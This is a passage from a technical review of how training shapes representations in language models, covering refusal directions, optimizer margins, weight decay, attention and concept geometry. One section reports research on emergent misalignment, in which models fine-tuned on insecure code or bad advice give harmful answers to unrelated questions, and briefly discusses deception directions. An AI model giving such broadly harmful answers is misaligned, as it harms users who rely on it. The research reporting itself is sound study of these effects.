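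Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, attributes the direction to the repetitive openings of refusals. Suppose every refusal in the training data begins with the token "I", as in "I'm sorry". For a request x, the gradient of the loss on that token with respect to the final embedding is

Σ p(y | x)·g(y) − g(I),

where the sum runs over all tokens y. A step against this gradient moves the embedding toward the unembedding of "I". This part of the step is the same for every request, whether it concerns weapons or fraud. If refusals instead begin with many different tokens, the steps point in more varied directions.

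Labunets measures this variety by the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It equals 1 if all rows lie along one direction. If each row marks the first token of one refusal, the stable rank is one divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common token, so it is 1 if all refusals start with the same token and 16 if 16 first tokens are equally common. The model's own predictions, its unembeddings and the earlier layers can all make the stable rank of the internal vectors differ from this value, so Labunets also measures it on those vectors.

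One study compared checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. The base model rarely refused, and this method found no effective refusal direction in it. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had one closely aligned with the final model's. The checkpoints differ in several ways at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one training stage.

Labunets also trained the final model for single steps on refusals and recorded how its internal vectors changed. At layer 7, the average change pointed along the refusal direction, while steps on compliant answers moved the vectors the opposite way. For sets of 60 requests, the stable rank was only about 1 to 3, both for these changes and for the differences between the harmful requests' vectors and the harmless mean.

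In a controlled test, he fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings. More openings led to a higher stable rank and made the refusals harder to remove by deleting one direction. So the training data partly determine how many directions refusal uses, at least in this small model. The explanation relies on gradients, but it doesn't show that gradient descent prefers one of several solutions that fit the same refusals equally well, because changing the openings changes the training task.

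*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that base models already refuse some harmful requests and that researchers can extract a refusal direction from them, so fine-tuning may not create the direction from nothing. Later training changes this direction, and the base model's version has limited effect in the trained model. The number of directions also depends on the safety training method. After training with the method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), three models each had four to six directions that, when added individually, could reduce compliance with harmless requests to below 80%.

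Many studies show only that a refusal direction exists. For example, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracts a separate direction for each set of prompts and tests each direction by adding or removing it. This method can show how many directions affect refusal, but not why training produced them.

The same applies to deception. Labunets mentions it among the properties researchers control by steering, but finding a direction by contrasting honest and deceptive prompts doesn't show how that direction arose in training. The truth co-occurrence model doesn't explain deception either, because its false attributes are random errors, whereas deception requires a speaker who knows the truth and states something else. A model that infers personas might learn to represent such speakers, but Joshi and colleagues' experiments concern beliefs and reliability, not intent to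 mislead.

### Why narrow fine-tuning can have broad effects

In 2025 Betley and co-workers found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that 27% of answers to prompts outside the training domain were misaligned after fine-tuning on medical data, 35% after financial data and 27% after sports data. Similarly, but on a smaller scale, Joshi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to give false answers on some topics led it to give false answers on others.

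*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work by Turner, Soligo and co-workers in which the effect occurs even with rank-one adapters. A rank-one adapter adds a matrix with a single output direction to one of the model's weight matrices. The result therefore shows that one direction can be enough to produce broad misalignment. But the adapter can't write more than one direction, so the experiment doesn't show that unrestricted training would learn only one.

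Fine-tuning on bad medical advice tends to find a general solution rather than a narrow one, which would give bad medical advice and leave all other answers unchanged. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and co-workers (2026) argued that the general solution is much easier to reach, according to measures of efficiency and stability. If both solutions fit the fine-tuning data equally well, this preference would be an implicit bias in the sense used throughout this report.

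A linear example shows how such a preference could arise. Suppose a medical question has the features (3, 1, 0) and a financial question has (3, 0, 1). The first feature marks any request for advice, and the other two mark the topic. Fine-tuning must raise a "bad advice" score from 0 to 1 on medical questions. Gradient descent from zero can add only multiples of (3, 1, 0), so it reaches the weights (0.3, 0.1, 0). This solution is general, because it also raises the score of financial questions to 0.9. The smallest change that leaves financial questions at 0 is about (0.16, 0.53, −0.47), which has a norm of 0.73. The general solution has a norm of only 0.32 because it uses the strong feature that the two topics share. It is also less sensitive to random errors in the weights if those errors are proportional to the size of the change.

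In this example, the preference depends on what the model already represents. If the shared feature had a strength of 0.3 instead of 3, the same training would raise the financial score only to 0.08. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this dependence in Qwen models. Fine-tuning moved the internal vectors for training prompts and unrelated test prompts in similar directions. At the last token of the prompt, the shifts were more alike where the two kinds of prompts had overlapped more before fine-tuning. The model's vectors from before fine-tuning also predicted 20–50% of the variation across questions in how well aligned its answers were afterwards.

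Zhang and colleagues also looked for less misaligned solutions by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several cosine and cyclic learning-rate schedules. No run was substantially better aligned than another with a similar or higher training loss, and the apparent differences shrank as they used more test questions. In most of their other runs, a lower training loss went with more misalignment. These results are consistent with a strong preference for the general solution, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all the schedules could have led to the same minimum. They also didn't construct a narrow solution for comparison.

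Researchers also disagree about what needs explaining. Zhang and colleagues list two alternatives to a preference for simple solutions, namely that fine-tuning activates a harmful persona or that it releases harmful capabilities that earlier training had suppressed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the effect is. In its experiments, a difference in response length largely explained why a few aligned examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The paper also found only limited evidence of stable internal signatures of misalignment. If the direction varies with such details of the data, an explanation based on gradient descent alone can't account for it.

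## What changes with Adam, weight decay, noise and finite training

Most of the proofs so far assume plain gradient descent or gradient flow. Developers of language models nearly always use other optimizers, mainly Adam and its variant AdamW. They also add weight decay, estimate each gradient from a random batch of data, and stop after a fixed number of steps. Each of these choices can change which solution training reaches.

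### Each optimizer has its own margin

Steepest descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given length. That step depends on how we measure length. With Euclidean length, it follows the negative gradient, as in gradient descent. If length means the largest change in any single weight (the max norm), steepest descent becomes sign descent, which changes every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of each gradient entry. For linear classifiers on separable data, Gunasekar and colleagues proved that steepest descent maximises the margin in the norm used to measure its steps, where the margin is the smallest score divided by that norm of the weights.

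Suppose the data consist of one positive point at (2, 1), and training starts from zero. The gradient is always a multiple of (2, 1), so gradient descent moves along (2, 1). Sign descent raises both weights equally, so it moves along (1, 1). The cosine similarity of the two directions is 0.95. Gradient descent's direction maximizes the score divided by the Euclidean length of the weights, which is 2.24 for (2, 1) and 2.12 for (1, 1). Sign descent's direction maximizes the score divided by the largest absolute weight, which is 2.5 for (2, 1) and 3 for (1, 1).

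Sign descent also depends on the coordinate axes. If we describe the same point in axes turned by 45°, gradient descent still finds the same direction. Sign descent again raises both new weights equally, but in the old coordinates it now moves along (1, 0) and leaves the weight on the second input unchanged. Rotating all of a language model's embeddings and unembeddings together doesn't change its loss, but the choice of axes can still influence the directions that an optimizer like sign descent finds.

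### Adam on separable data

Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. It changes each weight by −η·m/(√v + ε), where η is the step size and ε is a stability constant, 10⁻⁸ by default. If a weight's gradient is steady, m/√v is close to 1 or −1, so Adam resembles sign descent.

Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that when Adam trains a linear classifier without ε, the classifier's max-norm margin converges to the largest possible value. They assume that each step uses all the data, that v averages over at least as long a period as m, and that no gradient entry is zero at the start. The step sizes must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. The weights are guaranteed to converge in direction only if a single direction has the largest margin. Several directions can tie for the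 largest margin. For example, if the data are the positive points (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1), every vector (1, c, −c) with c between −1 and 1 has the largest max-norm margin.

With a fixed positive ε, the gradients eventually become much smaller than ε and Adam turns into gradient descent with a rescaled step, which is why earlier work found that Adam maximises the Euclidean margin. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculate how long each phase lasts. If the step size shrinks like 1/√t, the updates start to follow the gradient after a number of steps proportional to (log 1/ε)². At that point the classifier still nearly maximises the max-norm margin. Getting within a fixed distance of the best Euclidean margin takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε, because the weight vector is already long and now grows too slowly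 to change direction quickly.

In simulations with ε = 10⁻¹¹, about 83% of the gap between the two kinds of classifier remained after the updates had become almost proportional to the gradient. The max-norm result may therefore describe practical training better than the Euclidean result, which describes the limit.

Both results assume that every step uses the full dataset. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that Adam's bias can change when each step uses only one example. On random data, per-sample Adam ended closer to the Euclidean direction, and the paper proves that it converges exactly to that direction for one special class of datasets. Stochastic gradient descent, by contrast, keeps its Euclidean bias at any batch size.

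For nonlinear networks, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* proves that Adam without ε can converge only to directions that satisfy the KKT conditions for the max-norm margin. The theorem assumes that the direction converges, that its margin is positive and that the step size shrinks, and it excludes ordinary ReLU networks. In experiments classifying handwritten digits as even or odd, gradient descent with normalised steps reached the largest Euclidean margin, while Adam and sign descent with momentum reached the largest max-norm margins.

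### Do concept vectors still become parallel?

In the simplified model of Jiang and colleagues, all concept vectors of one concept solve the same classification problem with the same two embeddings. They become parallel if the optimizer leads them all to the same direction, whichever direction that is. Under the conditions of Zhang, Zou and Cao, Adam does this whenever the max-norm solution is unique, which holds with probability 1 for two random embeddings. The concept vectors therefore still become parallel under Adam if the embeddings are fixed.

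The proof for jointly trained embeddings doesn't carry over to Adam, because it relies on gradient descent preserving a symmetry between the vectors. Updates that treat each coordinate separately, as Adam's do, generally don't preserve this symmetry, because two vectors of the same length can have very different entries.

The full loss causes another difficulty. Suppose the gradient for gender pushes female words along a = (2, 1) and male words the opposite way, while the gradient for royalty pushes royal words along b = (−1, 2) and common words the opposite way. Suppose also that the gender push is three times as strong for common words:

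| Word | Combined push | Gradient step | Sign step |
|---|---|---|---|
| queen | a + b | (1, 3) | (1, 1) |
| king | −a + b | (−3, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| woman | 3a − b | (7, 1) | (1, 1) |
| man | −3a − b | (−5, −5) | (−1, −1) |

A gradient step changes queen − king by (4, 2) and woman − man by (12, 6). The royalty push cancels in both differences, so the changes are parallel. A sign step changes them by (2, 0) and (2, 2), which have a cosine similarity of only 0.71, because taking signs before subtracting prevents the cancellation. This is a single step with invented numbers, so it doesn't show that Adam ends with less parallel vectors. But a proof for Adam on the full loss couldn't rely on different concepts cancelling, as a proof for gradient descent could.

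Jiang and colleagues repeated their simulations with Adam, using every kind of context. These are the average cosine similarities:

| Concepts | Unembeddings, SGD | Unembeddings, Adam | Between spaces, SGD | Between spaces, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.910 | 0.980 | 0.926 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.973 | 0.965 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 0.985 | 0.984 | 0.975 |
| 6 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
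| 7 | 0.995 | 0.966 | 0.981 | 0.929 |

Adam's values are slightly lower throughout, most clearly for three and seven concepts. The learning rates also differed (0.001 for Adam and 0.1 for SGD), so the gap may not be due to the optimizer. Linear representations evidently don't require the Euclidean bias. Adam may have its own bias toward a shared direction, or the loss, the data and the small number of dimensions may produce linearity with any reasonable optimizer. These runs aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

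### Muon and the spectral norm

Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, averages recent gradients and sets all the nonzero singular values of the result to 1. Practical versions only approximate this. Without the averaging, Muon is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value.

*Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) proves that linear classifiers trained with Muon maximise the spectral-norm margin, including with more than two classes, according to the summary in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*. This newer paper extends the result to smooth homogeneous networks with two classes, where the relevant norm is the largest spectral norm of any layer. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) studies when Muon loses its spectral bias. The Frobenius norm, which gradient descent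 favours, is the Euclidean norm of a matrix's entries.

Muon can also remove the gradual growth in rank described earlier. In the four-word example with extra contexts for royalty, royalty was twice as strong as gender, and gradient descent on two small factors learned royalty first. If the factors already align with these two parts and Muon runs without averaging, it rescales both parts' gradients to strength 1, so they grow equally fast. Gender then reaches its full strength when royalty is only halfway to its own. Gradient descent on these factors therefore learns concepts in order of strength, but another optimizer may not.

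### What weight decay adds

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² from earlier sections. The weights then converge to finite values instead of growing forever.

In Jiang and colleagues' simplified problem with fixed embeddings, the penalised loss has exactly one minimum. Any optimizer that reaches it gives all of a concept's vectors the same value, regardless of the starting point. This holds even for the inseparable embeddings for which their Theorem 4 fails. But the vectors are then parallel because of the explicit penalty, not an implicit bias.

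Weight decay can also make the vectors parallel much sooner. In the earlier example, two concept vectors start at (0, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 3), and training adds a growing shared part to both. Without weight decay, their cosine similarity is 0.83 at time 100. With λ = 0.01, the original parts shrink like e^(−0.01t), and the cosine similarity is about 0.95 at time 100 and 0.999 at time 300, but the loss levels off at about 0.07 instead of approaching zero.

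AdamW shrinks the weights separately from Adam's rescaled gradient step. Zhang, Zou and Cao cite Xie and Li's result that if AdamW converges, its limit satisfies the KKT conditions for minimising the loss with a bound on the largest weight. For the point (2, 1), if each step keeps adding η to both weights, the shrinkage ηλw balances it at w = (1/λ, 1/λ). The weights therefore end up in the direction (1, 1), as they do under Adam, but with finite length.

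When a model multiplies two trained matrices, weight decay on both acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. With squared error and a penalty of strength λ, a component of strength s in the targets shrinks to s − λ, or disappears if λ is at least s. This can make concepts more linear. Suppose shape has a strength of 1, its interaction with colour has a strength of 0.25, and each item has its own vector. Without decay, balanced factors give an interaction ratio of 0.25 and α = 0.6. With λ = 0.2, the strengths fall to 0.8 and 0.05, and α rises to 0.88. With λ = 0.25, the interaction disappears and α is 1. But strong decay also removes weak concepts.

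### How gradient noise selects a representation

When each step uses a random batch, the gradient varies from step to step. With a small step size η, stochastic gradient descent behaves approximately as if it minimised the loss plus η times the average squared gradient of a single example. This extra term favours some perfect fits over others.

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, analyse this term in deep linear networks placed between fixed, invertible linear maps. The targets are a linear function of the input plus noise that is independent of the input. As in the linear autoencoders of Shi and colleagues, many hidden geometries allow a perfect fit. They prove that the perfect fits with the smallest extra term all have the same geometry, up to rotation and scale, in every hidden layer. This holds even for networks with different widths and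 depths, trained on differently transformed versions of the same inputs.

The autoencoder with features e·x and outputs w·e·x shows why. Its gradient with respect to w is proportional to e, and with respect to e it is proportional to w. If the inputs and the noise have unit variance, the extra term is proportional to e² + w². Among solutions with we = 1, this term is smallest at e² = w² = 1. Gradient flow keeps e² − w² fixed, but gradient noise breaks this conservation law. At the minimum, the features of the perpendicular inputs in the earlier two-feature example have a cosine similarity of zero instead of 0.83.

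In this setting, noise removes the dependence on initialization that Shi and colleagues found for gradient flow, but it doesn't make concept vectors parallel. Networks with the same geometry have the same α for every concept, though that value could be 0.

The theorem describes the minima of the modified loss and doesn't prove that training reaches them. Ziyin and Chuang also show that weight decay can undo the result, because weight decay balances the weights of neighbouring layers while noise balances their gradients. Transforming the targets also changes the geometry. In real models, they report a typical alignment score of around 0.2, where 1 is perfect alignment.

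### How much of the limit a finite run reaches

Under gradient descent, the error in the direction shrinks only like 1/log t, because the gradient shrinks with the loss. Optimizers that rescale the gradient can avoid this slowdown. Fan and Szepesvári cite a margin convergence rate of 1/t for gradient descent with normalised steps. For Adam with step sizes proportional to t^(−a), Zhang, Zou and Cao bound the margin error by a multiple of t^(−a/2) if a is below 2/3 and of t^(−(1−a)) if a is between 2/3 and 1. If a = 1, the bound is again proportional to 1/log t.

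For the two concept vectors from the weight-decay example, sign descent without decay increases their shared part by η at every step. Their cosine similarity reaches 0.99 once the step sizes add up to about 21, compared with 1.5 billion for gradient flow.

The learning-rate schedule limits this sum. A rate that falls linearly from 0.001 to zero over 20,000 steps adds up to 10, which is enough for a cosine of only 0.96. The same sum limits weight decay, which with λ = 0.01 would shrink the original parts of the vectors by only about 10%.

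Stopping training earlier leaves concept vectors less parallel in the model of Jiang and colleagues, but can leave them more parallel in the linear networks of Yang and colleagues, where α may peak before training ends.

Several results describe finite training. For a below 1, Zhang, Zou and Cao's bound applies after a number of steps polynomial in the number of examples and dimensions, among other quantities. Fan and Szepesvári give the order of magnitude of their transition times, but not the exact power of 1/ε. Yang and colleagues' equations give α at every moment, and Ravfogel and colleagues' theorem covers exactly three steps. Both theorems of Jiang and colleagues and the results on Adam and Muon in nonlinear networks describe only the limit.

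Finite-sample bounds specify how many examples are enough for a result to hold on new data. The margin theorems concern a fixed training set, so they don't provide such bounds by themselves. Wen and Li's analysis of contrastive learning bounds the number of training steps and labelled examples needed for a probe to read the features well, but it doesn't give corresponding bounds for α.

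## How far the proofs reach toward trained transformers

The theorems on parallel concept vectors assume that some tokens never follow a given context, that the model trains on the same data repeatedly, that embeddings are free vectors, that dimensions are plentiful, and that the model has no attention or normalisation. None of these assumptions holds exactly for a large language model.

### Text that a model sees only once

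Thrampoulidis's theorem allows several tokens to follow a context, but it requires that some tokens never do. It also assumes a fixed corpus that the model can fit exactly. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, point out that language models' corpora are too large to fit exactly. A model that sees most of its text once or a few times approximately minimises the expected loss over all text of that kind. Few tokens then have a probability of exactly zero, since even "She is a king" will appear somewhere.

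If the wrong word has a small but nonzero probability, this limits how parallel the concept vectors can become. In the earlier example, two concept vectors start at (0, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 3), and training adds a shared part (L, −L, 0, 0) to both. If the wrong word has probability q, L stops growing at ln((1 − q)/q). For q = 0.001, this is 6.9, which limits the cosine similarity to 0.91. For q = 0.000001, the cosine similarity is limited to 0.98. The vectors still become nearly parallel, but their starting values don't become negligible unless weight decay removes them.

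### Equal losses, different representations

With fresh data at every step, an implicit bias can only be a preference among models with the same expected loss. Liu and colleagues looked for such a preference using artificial text from sources with known probabilities, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss. The sources were a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token from each), and the language model OPT, restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. They trained transformers with 2 million to 730 million weights, and recurrent networks for the Markov text, to fill in masked tokens. They then tested the models on classification tasks by fine-tuning them or fitting linear probes.

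Near the lowest possible loss, models with almost the same loss performed differently on these tasks. In a 41-million-weight transformer trained on the grammar, probe accuracy kept rising after the loss levelled off. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Ordinary training also worked better than training with an added objective designed to harm performance on the later tasks without raising the loss.

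For comparison, Liu and colleagues fitted probes to a vector of the true token probabilities, with one entry per token. This corresponds to a model that predicts perfectly but has no structure beyond its predictions, much like the earlier construction with one dimension per token. Probes on the trained models were more accurate.

These results seem to conflict with Marconato and colleagues' theorem, which implies that probes should work equally well on two diverse models with the same dimension and the same predictions. But the theorem covers only the vectors that produce the predictions. The loss in these experiments depends on the prediction at the masked position, while the probes read the vectors at all positions, so the vectors at the other positions could differ between the models.

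Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to flatness, which they measure by summing the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. A smaller sum means a flatter minimum. They prove that stochastic gradient descent is biased toward flatter minima among models with the lowest possible loss, and find that flatter models did better on the later tasks. However, they trained the models with AdamW, which the theorem doesn't cover.

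Flatness can affect the geometry of a representation. In the one-dimensional autoencoder with features e·x and outputs w·e·x, the sum of second derivatives is proportional to e² + w², the same quantity that gradient noise minimises. But the argument doesn't imply that a flat minimum has parallel concept vectors, and probe accuracy doesn't measure parallelism.

Later work has studied the connection between flatness and performance on new tasks. *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints* (2024) proposes choosing checkpoints by their free energy, a Bayesian measure that favours low-loss weights surrounded by many other low-loss weights. *Nexus* (2026) reports better generalisation to later tasks at the same pretraining loss.

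*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), however, cites several studies in which loss predicts most of the performance on later tasks. It also proposes testing whether flatness helps to rank fine-tuned models with equal validation loss. If it doesn't, the flatness explanation would be refuted for those models. Liu and colleagues found the clearest differences close to the lowest possible loss, which they consider computationally hard to reach on real text.

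### Deep networks with too few dimensions

The margin theorems for deep networks don't need free embeddings, but they guarantee only a stationary point and don't cover softmax attention. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) studies a single softmax attention layer in the limit of many heads, which are attention computations that run in parallel. If gradient flow converges in this setting, it reaches a global minimum of the loss. The result doesn't cover normalisation, residual connections or feed-forward layers. Different global minima could also still have different geometries.

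A limited number of dimensions restricts orthogonality more than parallelism. A model with 4,096 dimensions can have at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions, so if it has more concepts than that, they can't all be exactly orthogonal. The vectors of each concept can still be parallel to one another, as they nearly were in Jiang and colleagues' simulations. However, Jiang and colleagues' theorem on joint training and Zhao and colleagues' nuclear-norm theorem both require far more dimensions than language models have.

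### What attention learns when the rest is frozen

Attention combines information from different positions in a text. It gives each token vector xₜ the attention score xₜ·Wz, where z is the vector of the current token and W is the product of two trained matrices, K and Qᵀ. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the token vectors.

In *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) analyse a one-layer model that classifies whole sequences. They train W, or K and Q separately, and freeze the token vectors and the linear classifier v that reads the output. For a sequence with label Y, which is +1 or −1, a token xₜ is more useful when Y·(v·xₜ) is larger. The output is a weighted average of the token vectors, so the loss is lowest when the most useful token receives all the weight. A softmax never gives a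 token a weight of exactly 1, so W has to keep growing for that weight to approach 1.

Their max-margin problem is to find the smallest W for which

(x_best − xₜ)·Wz ≥ 1

for every other token in every sequence. Suppose the tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first is more useful, and z = (1, 0). The smallest W turns z into (½, −½), which gives the tokens scores of ½ and −½. Multiplying W by 5 raises the first token's weight to 99.3%.

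The meaning of "smallest" depends on which matrices are trained. Tarzanagh and colleagues minimise the loss under a limit on the size of the weights, then let the limit grow. If they train W directly, its direction approaches the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm. If they train K and Q, the product approaches a solution with the smallest nuclear norm, so splitting W into two matrices introduces a low-rank bias.

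For gradient descent itself, Tarzanagh and colleagues prove convergence only when training W directly, and only under further conditions. Gradient descent can also settle on the wrong tokens. If a selected token is more useful than all its closest competitors, and training starts near the corresponding direction with large enough weights, gradient descent converges to that direction even if a more useful token exists elsewhere in the sequence. In experiments with five random sequences of five tokens, the share of runs that found the best solution approached 100% as the number of dimensions grew. Tarzanagh and colleagues conjecture general conditions for finding the best solution but don't prove them.

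If a nonlinear network processes the attention output, attention may need to combine several tokens. They propose that W then splits into a finite part, which sets the proportions of the selected tokens, and a growing part, which suppresses the others. This resembles Thrampoulidis's result for unembeddings, but the evidence is experimental. On small random problems, excluding cases with attention weights between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, the predicted and trained W had an average correlation above 0.99 in higher dimensions.

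These results describe which tokens attention selects, not how the frozen token vectors are arranged. Once attention selects a single token, a full transformer multiplies that token's vector by a value matrix. This linear map keeps parallel concept vectors parallel unless it sends them to zero. It can make nonparallel ones parallel only by shrinking or removing their interaction. If the attention weights depend on the concept, the output may gain a new interaction.

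### Training attention together with other weights

Several later results extend the margin theory. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) uses linear attention, which has no softmax. The prediction can then be linear in the trained matrix, so the theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies directly. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) proves, under technical assumptions, that a minimal attention model trained with squared error converges to a max-margin direction. In *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025), attention first makes the two classes separable, then the linear layer after it approaches the max-margin direction.

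Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, also train the token vectors, though for only one step. Their model uses a fixed output vector v to label texts as positive or negative. The first gradient step moves each token's vector along v, in proportion to how much more often the token occurs in positive texts than in negative ones. Positive and negative words therefore move in opposite directions along one line, which is a simple linear representation of sentiment.

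Wu and colleagues then freeze the token vectors and train the vector that controls attention. If its direction converges, it solves a max-margin problem and selects every token that reveals a label. The theorem assumes exactly one such token per text and requires more than 10⁴⁴ dimensions even for two texts of two tokens each. The predicted pattern still appeared in a two-layer model trained on real film and business reviews with no frozen weights.

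Joint training can also make attention more selective than the task requires. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, study a weighted average of several trainable vectors, with trainable attention scores and a fixed target direction. Uniform attention could fit the target just as well, but the vector that initially points furthest toward the target gains attention. It then receives a larger share of the next update, which increases its lead, and under gradient flow its attention weight tends to 1.

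This implicit bias of gradient flow depends on the softmax. The proven bound on the other weights shrinks only like 1/log t, and the analysis doesn't cover adaptive steps or gradient noise. In experiments by Varre and colleagues, transformers trained on a copying task concentrated attention on one token with softmax attention, but not with unnormalised sigmoid or linear attention.

None of these theorems covers a deep transformer with normalisation in which all weights train together on next-token prediction. Normalisation limits the length of the final embedding, so logits can't grow through longer embeddings as they do in Jiang and colleagues' theorem on joint training.

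### How the number of directions changes during training

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) examines how representations change during training, using published checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights and Pythia models with up to 12 billion. It uses a score called RankMe to measure the effective number of directions along which the last token's vector varies. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, RankMe is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Two directions with equal shares give a score of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give 1.4.

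The loss fell almost steadily, but RankMe went through three phases. It first collapsed while the learning rate was still rising, and early checkpoints produced repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold as the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training data. Finally, the variance concentrated in fewer directions while accuracy on factual questions kept improving. Middle layers went through the same phases.

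The growth equation of Saxe and colleagues can reproduce the first two phases. In the earlier two-factor example, royalty's final strength is twice gender's, but both start at the same small strength, so RankMe starts at 2. Royalty grows first, and RankMe falls below 1.2 around time 1.5. As gender catches up, RankMe returns to about 1.9 by time 4. The equation doesn't produce a third phase, because each factor grows to its final strength and stays there. Using toy models, Li and colleagues attribute the phases to a combination of cross-entropy loss, very unequal token frequencies, and a vocabulary much larger than the number of dimensions.

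The directions with the most variance were not the most important for answering questions. Removing the top ten from OLMo-2-7B's vectors barely changed its accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions (97.0% before, 96.6% after). Keeping only the top ten reduced accuracy to 15.5%, and keeping only the top 50 reduced it to 30.8%. A low-rank approximation of the vectors would therefore discard much of what the model needs. RankMe measures only how the variance is spread, so it also can't show whether concept vectors are parallel.

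### How often a pair must occur together

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, provide more direct evidence about when linear structure appears. They studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they took the subject's middle-layer vector s and used eight examples to estimate a matrix W and a vector b such that Ws + b approximates the final vector for the answer. They tested this map by using it to edit the subject's vector and measuring how often the model changed its answer to the intended one, a score they call causality.

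This kind of linearity is broader than parallel concept vectors. In the special case where W is the identity matrix, the offset from a country to its capital is the same for every country. With any other W, the offset can vary between countries.

The quality of the map depended strongly on how often subject and answer appeared together in the training data. In the OLMo models, the correlation between causality and this count was 0.82. Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations whose pairs had appeared together more than about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in the 6-billion-weight GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. Merullo and colleagues checked the OLMo models at eight points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, and found that the threshold held whether a relation reached it early or late.

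The theory of growth in order of strength predicts a similar pattern. Learning a relation of strength s from a small starting value ε takes about (1/s)·ln(s/ε) time. If s is proportional to how often the relation's pairs occur, the number of occurrences by then is proportional to s times this time, or ln(s/ε), which barely depends on s. A rare relation therefore takes longer to learn than a common one but needs about as many examples. This calculation assumes a linear network and squared error, so it offers only a possible reason for the threshold.

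Merullo and colleagues relate their co-occurrence threshold to Jiang and colleagues' condition of matching log-odds. But the threshold doesn't test that condition, because a count of co-occurrences doesn't show whether log-odds match. It doesn't test the margin theory either, because that theory doesn't predict a particular number of examples.

The evidence is also correlational, and common relations may differ from rare ones in other ways. Lee and colleagues consider it an open question whether frequency causes linear representations. Frequency could just help a model learn a fact, and learning the fact could then produce the linear map. At least one relation doesn't fit this account. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but causality was only 44%. These pairs had occurred together only about 21 times on average, so the model can apparently recall some rare facts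 without one linear map for the whole relation.

### Concepts that are not single directions

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some this way. Two of their counterexamples to the strong hypothesis help show what the theorems cover. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B place the days of the week and the months of the year on circles. Csordás and colleagues found that GRUs, a type of recurrent network, encode a token's position by magnitude, so the vectors for different positions form concentric layers.

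In any representation, the steps from each day of the week to the next can't all point in the same direction. The seven steps from Monday back to Monday add up to zero, and vectors that point in the same direction can't sum to zero. The theorems of Jiang and colleagues don't cover this case, because their concepts have only two values and the day of the week has seven.

The low-rank theory can even predict that the days of the week form a circle. In the word2vec-like model of Karkada and colleagues, word vectors come from the leading eigenvectors of a matrix of word associations. Suppose the entry for two days is 1 if they are the same, 0.5 if they are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The largest eigenvalue, 2, belongs to a constant vector. The next two are both 1.62, and their eigenvectors are a sine and a cosine wave around the week. Together, these two waves space the seven days evenly around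 a circle. A linear probe can still separate the weekend from the other days, because Saturday and Sunday are next to each other on the circle.

In a simplified magnitude code, suppose token A is (1, 0) and token B is (0, 1) in the first position, and both vectors are half as long in the second. Moving A from the first position to the second changes its vector by (−0.5, 0), and moving B changes B's by (0, −0.5). These changes are perpendicular, so α = 0. But replacing A with B changes the vector in the same direction in both positions. By the cone definition, the difference between the two tokens is linear but position is not.

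The theorems on next-token prediction don't exclude this code either, because they concern the final embedding, whereas a recurrent network's state also has to store tokens for later use.
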